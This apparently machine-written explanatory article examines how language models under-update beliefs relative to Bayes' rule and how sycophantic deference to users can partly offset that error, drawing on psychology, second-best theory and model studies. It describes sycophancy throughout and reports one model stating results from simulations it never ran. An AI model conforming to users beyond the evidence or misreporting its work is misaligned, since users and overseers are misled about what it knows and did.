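# When deference to users accidentally corrects a language model's under-updating

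## What it means for a language model to update a belief

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a probability for almost any claim if a user asks for one. When the user adds relevant evidence, the probability usually changes. Bayes' rule, a mathematical formula, gives the amount it should change, but language models often change it too little. They also tend to shift it towards whatever the user seems to think, whether or not the user has grounds for it.

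Under-updating and deference to users can offset each other. Suppose a model reads the first half of a negotiation over a used car and puts the chance of a deal at 0.40. It then learns that the buyer has asked when to pick the car up. By the model's own estimates, buyers ask this in 60 percent of the negotiations that end in a deal and in 10 percent of those that don't. Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 0.80, but the model answers 0.60. The user, who has read the same transcript and knows nothing more, then says they believe there will be a deal, and the model raises its answer to 0.75. That is much closer to 0.80, but the model has not become any better at handling evidence. If the user had said they expected no deal, the same deference could have lowered the answer to about 0.43.

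The car example is fictional, but *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measured the same pattern in several models and called it a "compensatory distortion".

Here, a model's "belief" means only the probability it states, or one that its outputs imply, as when a researcher asks the same yes-or-no question many times and counts the answers. This definition assumes nothing about inner states. Atwell and colleagues also define belief this way, and call such probabilities "behavioral commitments". They reason that someone who relies on a model for a decision has to work with the number it gives, however consistent its internals may be. Other researchers do study the internals. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model writes out during a game with probabilities extracted from its internal workings by a simple linear model.

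### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability of a claim before the evidence arrives is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Between them stands the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in odds, p/(1−p), so that a probability of 0.80 becomes odds of 4 to 1. Write Bayes' rule once for the claim being true and once for its being false, divide the first by the second, and the overall probability of the evidence cancels. What remains is

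posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

For the car, the prior odds are 0.40/0.60, or two thirds. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.10, or 6. The posterior odds are therefore 4, a probability of 0.80.

The psychologist Ward Edwards promoted this form of the rule in the 1960s as a basis for military warning systems. In *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (1966), he described its advantages. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the result. The posterior from one piece of evidence serves as the prior for the next, and the order of the evidence makes no difference.

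Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence is correct only when the pieces are independent of each other, given whether the claim is true. Edwards gave the example of a murder inquiry in which the suspect is left-handed and the fatal blow came from behind and to the left. Together these findings count for much more than the product of their separate ratios, because left-handed people find it easier to strike from the left. Two pieces of evidence can also overlap and count for less than the product. A user's opinion is often not independent of the other evidence. If the user formed it from the same transcript, it adds nothing for an ideal reader who has already extracted everything the transcript contains.

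Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a belief's log odds should change by the log of the likelihood ratio. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* uses this equality as its test of consistent updating. In natural logarithms, the buyer's question should have raised the model's log odds by 1.79. It raised them by 0.81, or 45 percent of the correct amount, and the user's remark then raised them by another 0.69.

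Log odds also account for the fact that the same change in probability takes stronger evidence near 0 or 1. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.60 takes a likelihood ratio of 1.5, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99, a tenth of that change, takes a ratio of about 2.

### Edwards and the poker chips

Under-updating means moving a belief less than the evidence warrants. Psychologists call it conservatism, and they studied it in people for decades before anyone looked for it in language models. The standard illustration is a puzzle that Edwards posed in 1968, which the economist Daniel Benjamin works through in his 2019 handbook chapter, *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*. One urn holds 70 percent red chips and 30 percent blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. The task is to estimate how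 likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red urn.

Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so only the surplus of four reds matters. The odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97. According to Edwards, most people's intuitive answer is around 70 or 80 percent. That is far too low in log odds. An answer of 70 percent would be correct for a surplus of one red chip, and 80 percent for a surplus of about 1.6. This fits the rule of thumb that Edwards drew from the research as a whole in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should.

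Benjamin points out that the urn puzzle was hypothetical, but it was based on real laboratory work. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes a version with five University of Michigan undergraduates. The experimenter showed them a bag, told them the possible mixes of chips and how many bags of each type there were, and drew twenty chips one at a time with replacement. The students revised their probabilities after every draw, over 24 sequences. Where Bayes' rule gave more than 0.999, they typically answered between 0.80 and 0.90. Most of them behaved as if a 70/30 bag were closer to 53/47.

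A simple formula fitted these answers well. People act as though they raise the likelihood ratio to some power k below 1 before multiplying it by the prior odds. On the log scale, k is the fraction of the proper distance that they move. In a second experiment in the same report, the students who expressed their probabilities by dividing 100 washers between two pegs had individual values of k from about 0.15 to 0.31. Overall, k was 0.31 for the group that stated odds aloud and 0.35 for the group that set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. Each group had only five people, and their values varied widely, so the exact figures don't deserve much trust. Still, part of the conservatism evidently came from how people were asked, though a good deal of it remained under every method.

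People under-update most when the evidence is strong. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that conservatism shrank as each chip became less informative, and the 1965 report includes a case in which people over-updated on nearly worthless evidence. So the same person can under-update on one problem and over-update on another. Under-updating is more common across the literature, though. Benjamin pooled 147 results from 14 papers in which the two hypotheses started out equally likely, and found that people's log odds averaged about a fifth of the correct value. The figure was nearer two fifths in the experiments that paid participants for accuracy.

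Edwards argued that people fall short because they understand each chip well enough but fail at combining them. He proposed having people estimate only the likelihood ratios and a computer multiply them. In his 1966 trials, this arrangement was at least twice as efficient as the next best at extracting certainty from the same information. Similarly, a language model that ends up at 0.60 instead of 0.80 may have misestimated how strongly the buyer's question counted as evidence, or it may have estimated this correctly but failed to update accordingly. A researcher can tell which only by asking for the likelihoods separately.

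Language models also under-update, though not uniformly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares observed with expected updates, much as Benjamin did for people, and reports that every model tested updated too little. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models approximated Bayesian updating well by default, but deviated from it in predictable ways, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule.

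### Deference and sycophancy

Deference is the shift in a model's answer towards the view that the user expresses. Some deference is sensible, since an opinion can be evidence. Suppose the user in the car example had inside knowledge of such sales, and predicted a deal in 60 percent of the cases that ended in one and in 40 percent of the cases that didn't. The prediction would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a good reasoner would multiply the odds by that ratio, raising them from 1.5 to 2.25. The model raised them to 3. Sycophancy is deference beyond what the user's view justifies as evidence. The user in the original example was uninformed and their view had no value as evidence, so the whole shift was sycophancy.

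In ordinary speech, "sycophancy" also covers flattery, but most research on language models concerns the narrower tendency to conform to the user's opinion. Conforming, unlike flattery, can raise or lower the probability a model gives. Some of these shifts may not be social. If the user mentions a number, the model's estimate may move towards it no matter who supplied it, an effect known as anchoring.

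The usual explanation for sycophancy is the last stage of chatbot training, in which people compare or rate candidate answers and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. If raters tend to like answers that agree with them, this training rewards agreement along with accuracy. Atwell and colleagues have a related worry when they propose ranking a model's answers by their consistency with Bayes' rule instead of by "potentially biased human preferences".

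### Calibration and coherence

Calibration and coherence are two common standards for judging whether a user's remark improved a model's probability. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70 percent of the claims to which it gives a 70 percent probability turn out true. A model is coherent if its probabilities are consistent with one another under the rules of probability, even if they don't match the world.

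A model can easily be coherent without being calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose half of all days in a town are cloudy, and it rains on 80 percent of cloudy days and 20 percent of clear ones. A model that assigns rain a probability of 0.90 and dry weather 0.10 every day is coherent, because the two add up to 1, but it is badly calibrated, because it rains on only half the days. A second model assigns rain 0.80 on cloudy days and 0.20 on clear ones, but assigns dry weather 0.50 every day. Its probabilities for rain are perfectly calibrated, and so are its probabilities for dry weather, but the model is incoherent because the two add up to 1.30 on a cloudy day.

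Researchers can check whether a model's beliefs are coherent without knowing the correct answer. Northeastern University's *The AI industry has a problem*, a news article about research by Atwell and colleagues, gives an example in which a woman invites a close friend to her wedding in another state and the friend decides not to go. No later event will settle whether that decision was moral, so a researcher cannot check a model's probability of 0.70 against the outcome. The researcher can still ask the model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, and check whether the posterior follows from the prior and likelihoods.

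A benchmark built this way is only as accurate as the likelihoods that go into it. The contents of the bag determine the likelihoods in the poker chip example, but in the car buyer and wedding guest examples they come from the model under test and may also be wrong. Suppose the model in the car example had put the likelihood ratio of the buyer's question at 3 instead of 6. Its Bayesian benchmark would then be 0.67 rather than 0.80. The first answer of 0.60 would miss that benchmark by 0.07 and the deferential answer of 0.75 would miss it by 0.08, so the remark would count as slightly harmful rather than as a large improvement.

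## The arithmetic of two errors that cancel

Suppose everyone agrees on the likelihoods, so that the benchmark itself is not in dispute. A short formula then describes a model that both under-updates and defers:

stated log odds = prior log odds + c × e + s × u.

Here e is the log of the likelihood ratio, and c is the fraction of e that the model moves, which is below 1 when the model under-updates. The fraction c is like the power k that Edwards fitted to his students' answers. The user's stance u is +1 if the user believes the claim, −1 if they disbelieve it and 0 if they express no view, and s is how far the model moves towards the user's view. Atwell and colleagues measure deference in the same unit, as the change in log odds when an opinion is added to the prompt.

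As in the car example, the users here know nothing beyond the evidence that the model has seen, so all of s is sycophancy.

The benchmark is the prior log odds plus e. Subtracting it from the stated log odds leaves

error = s × u − (1 − c) × e.

Under-updating leaves a gap of (1 − c) × e. When the evidence favours the claim and the user agrees, the error disappears if s = (1 − c) × e. Any other push towards the benchmark still reduces the error if it is less than twice the gap. At exactly twice the gap, the model ends up as far above the benchmark as it was below. If c is greater than 1, the model has already overshot and an agreeing user can only increase the error, which is what Atwell and colleagues found in most of the models they tested.

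### An answer that is right by accident

With even prior odds and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, the benchmark is 0.90. A model with c = 0.5 uses only the square root of the likelihood ratio, so it reaches odds of 3 to 1 and answers 0.75. If s is the log of 3, about 1.10, an agreeing user multiplies those odds by 3, to 9 to 1, and the model answers exactly 0.90.

Removing only the deference returns the answer to 0.75, and removing only the under-updating raises the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. Either repair alone makes this answer worse. But if the user disagrees, the unrepaired model answers 0.50, as though it had seen no evidence. If there is no evidence and the user believes the claim, the model answers 0.75 when the right answer is 0.50.

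The cancellation also depends on how strong the evidence is. In the table, c and s stay the same and only the likelihood ratio changes.

| Likelihood ratio | Benchmark | No user view | User agrees | User disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 81 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

The gap grows with the evidence, while the push from the user stays the same size. The push is twice the gap at a likelihood ratio of 3, equal to it at 9, and half of it at 81, so exact cancellation should be rare. Partial improvement is much easier to get, since on the log-odds scale an agreeing user helps this model whenever the likelihood ratio is above 3. It would therefore not be surprising if a model looks somewhat better with an agreeing user than without one.

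Whether a user's agreement improves the model's answer depends on the scale used to measure error. At a likelihood ratio of 3, the agreement leaves the error in log odds the same size but shrinks the error in probability from 0.12 to 0.09. The probability scale penalizes overshooting even less at a ratio of 9, where the model's own answer of 0.75 misses the benchmark by 0.15 and an answer of 1.00 would miss it by only 0.10. On that scale, a model that answered 1.00 whenever the user agreed would therefore score better at this ratio than one that ignored the user. This affects how to interpret the results of Atwell and colleagues, who measure the shift in log odds but the error in probabilities.

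### The average over many users

How well the two errors offset each other overall depends on q, the share of cases in which users side with the evidence. This share can be well above one half even when users' views have no value as evidence, because the same transcript may have persuaded most of them.

If users split evenly, their pushes average out to zero and the mean log odds are as timid as they were without deference. The individual errors don't average out, though. Write g for the gap. The mean squared error in log odds is

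q × (s − g)² + (1 − q) × (s + g)² = g² + s² − 2sg(2q − 1).

Without deference, the mean squared error would be g². Deference lowers it only if q, the share of users who side with the evidence, is greater than 1/2 + s/(4g). If deference is very slight, a bare majority is enough. If it exactly fills the gap, as in the example, q must exceed three quarters. When the example's errors are measured in probabilities, the dissenting user causes a miss of 0.40, and q must exceed 86 percent for the mean squared error to fall.

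The same calculation shows when it is worthwhile to fix only one of the errors. In the example, removing either the deference or the under-updating leaves every user with an answer that is off by a factor of 3 in the odds. If both errors remain, users who side with the evidence get a perfect answer and everyone else gets one that is off by a factor of 9. With evenly split users, the root mean square error in probability is 0.28 for the unrepaired model, 0.15 without the deference and 0.12 without the under-updating. If all users side with the evidence, the figures are 0, 0.15 and 0.06. Whoever writes the test questions sets q, often without thinking about it, and that choice can determine whether the unrepaired model ranks last or first among the three.

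### Three things the formula takes for granted

The formula treats c as one number, but an average of 0.5 need not mean that the model goes half way each time. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found this pattern in 240 people who worked with an AI assistant and reported, after each piece of feedback, how likely the assistant was to be correct in future. On average, their reports moved 0.494 times as far as a Bayesian benchmark. But 67.3 percent of the changes were exactly zero, and the reports that did move went 0.949 times as far as the benchmark. Biswas and colleagues caution that a result based only on the reports that moved does not prove near-perfect learning underneath, and that a report may not change because of rounding.

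A language model could have the same profile. Suppose it ignores the evidence half the time and uses all of it the other half. With a likelihood ratio of 9, its answers are 0.50 and 0.90, and an agreeing user raises them to 0.75 and 0.96. The average log odds now match the benchmark, but neither answer equals the correct value of 0.90.

The formula also gives the prior its full weight. When the prior odds are even, a wrong weight makes no difference, because their logarithm is zero. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs as clues arrive, fits an equation of much the same form, with a separate weight on the earlier belief and separate terms for clues that carry no information. The weight on the earlier belief was below one, which pulled the reported log odds back towards even, while the weight on informative clues was too high. These are also two errors in opposite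 directions, though neither involves a user. The results did not support the study's hypothesis that empty clues would strengthen what people already believed.

The most doubtful assumption, I think it fair to say on the reader's behalf, is that c and s are independent.

The two errors could easily share a cause. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats factual sycophancy as an excess of the useful tendency to change an answer when the prompt contains a reliable correction. It concludes that separating the useful tendency from the excess "remains an open goal".

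A model of human belief makes the worry precise. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) describes people as weighing what they gain from a belief, including social acceptance, against a cost of moving away from their prior. For a claim that is either true or false, this kind of trade-off gives the formula above, where c is the weight on the evidence divided by the cost of moving, and s is the reward for agreeing divided by the same cost. Halving the cost therefore doubles both. In the running example, c becomes 1, which corrects the under-updating, but a user's opinion now multiplies or divides the odds by 9. A user who agrees gets 0.99, and one who disagrees still gets 0.50.

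### The theory of the second best

Economists studied the problem of partial repairs long before chatbots existed. In an idealised economy, perfect competition in every sector produces an efficient outcome. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if one sector cannot be repaired, making all the others as competitive as possible is not necessarily best.

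*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) presents the proof without the economics. Someone wants to maximise a quantity F that depends on several continuous variables, and a constraint G = 0 limits the possible combinations. At the best point, for each pair of variables, the rate at which one can replace the other without changing F equals the rate at which the constraint lets them trade. In symbols, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ, where subscripts denote partial derivatives.

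Suppose something forces one pair out of balance, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ for some k other than 1. Maximising F under this extra constraint puts a new factor into each of the other balance conditions. The factor depends on how the variables interact, and in general it is not 1. The original conditions for the other pairs can still be met, but meeting them is usually no longer best. It remains best if F and G are "separable", which means roughly that one can choose the best value of each variable without looking at the others.

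Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, applies this to probabilities. Anna has a degree of belief in A, in B and in not-B. She knows that A and B are independent and that the chance of both is 0.5. Daoust scores her on how far the product of her beliefs in A and B is from 0.5 and how far her beliefs in B and not-B are from adding up to 1, and restricts the combinations she can hold. Her best numbers are 0.77, 0.65 and 0.35, which have no error. When Daoust blocks one of the two balance conditions, Anna's best numbers become 0.89, 0.70 and 0.24. These also violate the other condition, although nothing forces her to do so. Her beliefs in B and not-B now add up to 0.94.

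Similar logic applies to a language model's two biases. The squared error (s × u − (1 − c) × e)² is not separable, because the best s depends on c. If c is fixed at 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the user agrees with the evidence, the best s is log 3 rather than zero.

Strictly, though, this is not a case of Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem. The two errors cancel by subtraction, which doesn't depend on the theorem. Daoust's conditions for applying it include at least three continuous variables and an initial constraint, and the formula for the two biases has neither. Wiens also shows that the kind of obstacle matters. In his example of a society that balances freedom, equality and security, a cap on equality raises the best level of security but leaves the balance condition between freedom and security intact. The surprising results come from blocking a balance condition, and a model whose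 c is stuck looks more like the cap.

The theorem shows that a partial repair won't necessarily help, not that it will do harm. Lipsey and Lancaster wrote that meeting more of the conditions is not "necessarily, or is even likely to be, superior", but their proof contains no probabilities, so "likely" needs separate support.

### Offsetting biases in human decisions

Besharov (2004), in *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, applied the theory to psychology. He begins with the example of an overconfident friend. Teaching the friend modesty may backfire if the overconfidence makes up for some other failing. He also cites a suggestion that overestimating what they will need in retirement may offset people's tendency to save too little for it.

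Besharov's formal example is a person deciding how much effort to put into a project today for a benefit tomorrow. This person overestimates what effort achieves, has preferences that change with time, and feels regret or satisfaction about the effort itself. Because all three biases affect one decision, many combinations of them can produce exactly the effort that an unbiased person would choose. Similarly, many combinations of c and s can produce the answer that an unbiased model would give. If the likelihood ratio is 9 and the user agrees, a model that ignores the evidence completely (c = 0) but multiplies the odds by 9 on the user's word also answers 0.90.

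Besharov draws several conclusions from this. Correcting every known bias has uncertain effects if others remain unknown. If correction takes resources, it can be rational to stop partway. And if nobody knows the right decision, finding biases does not show that the decision was wrong. The last point applies less to a language model when a researcher can calculate the benchmark.

He also suggests that a biased system may end up making reasonable decisions where only good decisions survive. *Second-best probability weighting* (Herold and Netzer, 2022) makes a similar argument about the human habit of overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones, which it interprets as compensation for biases in how people value payoffs. It is hard to see a comparable pressure on chatbots. If human raters reward agreement, training will increase s whether or not there is a gap to fill.

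Offsetting biases can also come from a single habit of mind. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue that decision makers treat each problem as unique. This makes their forecasts too optimistic, because they rely on their own plans and neglect past statistics. It also makes them too cautious, because they overlook how risks even out over many choices. An optimistic forecast may then lead a timid manager to make a sound investment, and correcting only the forecast could leave the manager too cautious to make it. The argument doesn't imply that the two errors are equal in size. Since they share a cause, a manager who learned to see each project as one of many might overcome both.

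*Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) quantifies the benefit in an example. A yoga class takes 10 units of effort and brings a reward of 19. A basic gym membership costs 1 now and 2 at the class, while a deluxe one costs 4 now and nothing later. An unbiased person buys the basic membership, attends and comes out 6 ahead. A second person feels immediate costs twice as strongly as later ones, hates to waste money already spent, and knows both things about themselves. They buy the deluxe membership to motivate themselves to attend, and come out 5 ahead. Without the dislike of waste, they would foresee never going, so they would buy nothing and gain nothing.

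The result here depends largely on self-knowledge, because someone with the same two biases who is unaware of them buys the basic membership and never uses it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the two biases soften each other in some situations and amplify each other in others, so one favourable example is little evidence that they will offset each other in the next.

Cancellation doesn't justify leaving both errors in place. Ng (2020), in *Effective altruism despite the second-best challenge*, answers the general second-best objection with what he calls third-best theory. He argues that when information is limited, concentrating on the most serious distortions can still raise expected welfare, with allowance for side effects that can be estimated. The running example is consistent with this when users are evenly split, since either repair alone then reduces the average error. Repairing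 both errors gives the benchmark in every row of the table, whatever the user believes. The objection would apply again only if a third error remained, such as a prior with the wrong weight.

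## Tests of language models against Bayes' rule

An agreeing user can correct a model's update only if the model would otherwise update too little. Tests with no user opinion in the prompt have had mixed results on whether models do. Smaller models that answer immediately often update too little, while several recent studies find that stronger models update too much. When the prompt supplies every number and the model can write out its reasoning first, recent models apply Bayes' rule almost exactly.

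Early evidence suggested that language models update too little. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) used a variant of the urn puzzle in which a wheel of fortune sets the prior probability of each urn and a single ball is the evidence. GPT-4, Claude-1 and other well-known models of the time gave the prior much more weight than the evidence. Those models are long out of date, and some later studies find the opposite.

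### Measuring the size of an update

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 combinations of claims, evidence and context. Each combination has two rival claims, for example that someone's favourite author is William Shakespeare or that it is Jane Austen, and a piece of evidence, such as that this person likes to read "social observers". The researchers used the probabilities that the model assigns to words to calculate how probable each claim is without the evidence, how probable the evidence is given each claim, and how probable each claim is once the evidence is in the text. The expected update is the log of the likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the change in log odds.

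Scores ran from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion parameters, and larger models almost always scored higher. These scores are correlations, so they measure how closely the points follow a line but not how steep the line is. If the correct updates are 1, 2 and 3, a model that moves by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 gets a perfect score of 1, and so does a model that moves by 3, 6 and 9.

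The researchers chose this measure after first trying the mean squared difference between the two updates. By that earlier measure, a model that assigned every word the same probability would have had zero error, since it would expect no update and make none. To cover what this measure leaves out, they also report the slope of the line, which was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the ten models they list. The highest value is close to the c of 0.5 in the running example.

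Some of this shortfall may come from the benchmark, because the expected updates are themselves estimates and random error in them flattens the fitted line. The correction most favorable to the models attributes all the scatter to this error and divides the slope by the square of the correlation. The slope then rises to between 0.74 and 0.93 for the largest model listed in each of the five families. These models probably did under-update, but perhaps by much less than half.

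The benchmark may be unreliable because the three probabilities came from separate instances of the model. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models about related future events in separate chats, and in most cases more than half of the sets of answers broke a basic rule of probability. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in thirty for Gemma 4 31B.

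Asking a model directly for a likelihood ratio may be worse. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that this gave inflated values that frequently favoured the wrong side. An inflated ratio makes a sensible update look too small. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude gave posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods, but in a related experiment 99 percent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96 percent of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio puts the benchmark at 1 whatever the prior, so a model can match it just by being certain. The benchmark of Atwell and colleagues also depends on probabilities the model itself supplies.

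The ten models were also base models, which predict text but have not been trained as chatbots. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports slopes for a chat model, Llama 3.1 70B, in repeated games. The model's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little in later ones, so c can vary even for one model on one task.

### Learning from a user's choices

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) tested chat models on a longer task. The model plays a flight-booking assistant for five rounds. In each round it recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and then learns which one a simulated user preferred. The user's choices reveal hidden preferences, but the user never states an opinion that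 the model could defer to. There are 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a program, the "Bayesian Assistant", to calculate the exact posterior. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations on new sets of flights, where guessing would get 33%.

| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
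| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Human participants | 39 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 57 | 76 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Most untrained models learned little after the first round. Neither prompting them to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds instead of five made a meaningful difference.

The test measures which flights a model recommends, not the probabilities it states, so under-updating alone need not lower accuracy. A model whose beliefs about the user moved only halfway from the starting point to the correct posterior could still recommend the same flights as the Bayesian Assistant, because at the starting point every set of preferences is equally likely and so all flights look equally good. The untrained models must have missed most of the information in the user's choices or relied on a rule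 of thumb. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues trained three smaller models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, which raised their final accuracy to between 68 and 76 percent. Training on the user's actual choices raised it to only 53 to 62 percent, even though the Bayesian Assistant often guesses wrong in the early rounds. The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and web shopping.

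Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the trained versions of Gemma 2 9B in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. The version trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant agreed with the Assistant's choice 84 percent of the time. The version trained on correct answers agreed 69 percent of the time, and the untrained model agreed little more often than chance. Changing the order of the first four rounds did not significantly affect either trained version, as Bayes' rule requires.

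Simple linear models could recover the user's likely preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions, but not from the untrained one. This suggests that the untrained model had hardly inferred the preferences, rather than inferring them and then underusing them in its recommendations. The version trained on correct answers, by contrast, had more information in its internal beliefs than it used in its recommendations.

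### Where models over-update

In one example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), GPT-4o almost entirely ignored its prior. It gave a probability of 0.96 to the claim that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, then 0.51 after reading 25 facts in favour and 25 against. If the facts balance exactly, their likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.96. Even the paper's own method, which pools the prior with beliefs formed from the evidence alone, gives 0.74.

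*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) finds a similar tendency in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. As they worked through an optimization problem, the models updated their beliefs more on new data than a rational agent would. This happened on every dataset, however much background information the prompt contained. The beliefs the researchers inferred from the models' actions agreed well with the models' stated beliefs, so exaggerated wording doesn't explain the result.

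The most detailed evidence comes from biology. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models hypotheses, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a cancer cell line. The models read up to 16 results from related experiments and stated a probability after each one. Another experiment, which the models did not see, determined whether the hypothesis was supported.

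This allowed Igoe and colleagues to compare each update with the outcomes. When a model doubles its odds on a hypothesis, the odds that the hypothesis turns out to be supported should be twice what they are when the model starts from the same belief and barely updates. They summarize the comparison as a slope. Unlike the slope for the base models, a value below 1 here means that the updates are too large. Every model's slope was below 1. Qwen3 30B, answering immediately and without further training, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large in log odds. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better, though both over-reacted at high reasoning effort. Only a version of Qwen3 trained on the task came close to 1, at 0.89.

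Random error can also lower this slope. If a model's updates were right on average but random error doubled their variance, the slope would be about one half, even though the model doesn't generally update too far. Anyone relying on such a model should still discount its updates, but a second bias in the opposite direction would not make them accurate. Random error would have to be very large to explain a slope of 0.13.

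Igoe and colleagues also describe the untrained models as "underconfident", by which they mean that the models' probabilities were too low overall, in a set where half of the hypotheses were supported. Telling the models to start from 0.5 helped somewhat. A model can thus start too low and still react too strongly to each result, and it might look like a cautious updater if judged only by its average probability.

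The models were also inconsistent about order, tending to give early results more weight than later ones. Writing out the reasoning reduced this effect by about 12 percent in the odds. Another check tested whether a supporting and an opposing result, when shown together, had an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the combined effect and the sum differed by a factor of nearly 6 in the odds. Reinforcement learning on the task reduced this factor to less than 1.3. A third version of Qwen3, trained as a classifier, made the most accurate forecasts, but its slope was only 0.41.

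### The weight behind a belief

How far a belief should move also depends on how much evidence already supports it. With a uniform prior, someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 both give the next toss a 0.50 chance of heads. If it comes up heads, the first person's estimate rises to 0.60 and the second's to only 0.51.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content, which is the current estimate, from its weight, which is the number of observations that estimate is worth. They showed nine open-weight models 64 coin tosses, either written out one by one or summarized as a count, and then 16 more. To calculate the weight, they divided the effect of the proportion of heads in the first 64 tosses on the final estimate by the effect of the proportion in the last 16, then multiplied by 16. For an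 ideal observer, the weight is 64 however the tosses are presented.

When the models answered directly, the 64 old tosses carried the weight of only 20 to 53 tosses if they were written out, and of 9 to 151 if they were given as a count. An ideal observer would give the 16 new tosses 20 percent of the combined weight. A model that weights the old tosses as 9 gives the new ones 64 percent, and a model that weights them as 151 gives the new ones 10 percent. The same evidence can therefore lead to over-updating or under-updating, depending on the model and on how the prompt presents it. Larger models were no closer to 64 on average.

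Some models almost ignored new tosses added to the old line of results, but responded to the same tosses on a new line. Li and colleagues suggest that the models keep no running tally of evidence and work out its weight from the text each time.

Like the coherence coefficient, this measure misses some errors. It is a ratio, so a model that responded half as strongly as it should to both old and new tosses would still get a weight of 64, even though all its estimates would be too close to 0.50.

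### What reasoning repairs

Li and colleagues also had three of the models reason before answering. These models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either format. When a model miscounted, it calculated its answer from the wrong count.

Filbry and colleagues found similar results on a harder problem. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and told the models the prior probability of each class and exactly how likely each experimental result was. Without reasoning, the newer models often picked the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability, so their errors did not consistently go in one direction. With reasoning, recent open-weight models came very close to the exact posterior, and their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors.

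In a version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation but sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When given a tool for running code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

In the biology task, by contrast, models over-reacted even at high reasoning effort. Edwards distinguished between judging how strong each piece of evidence is and combining the pieces. The protein and coin problems supply the information needed to calculate the likelihoods, so a model only has to combine the evidence, and reasoning helps greatly with that. In the biology task, a model must also judge how much an experiment on one drug reveals about another. Errors in that judgement would explain why reasoning helps so much less there, but no study has tested this by running the same models on both kinds of problem.

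### When a small update is rational

A small update can be correct, because a reader who suspects that the evidence is unreliable should update less than its stated strength implies. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, work out how such distrust would affect updating.

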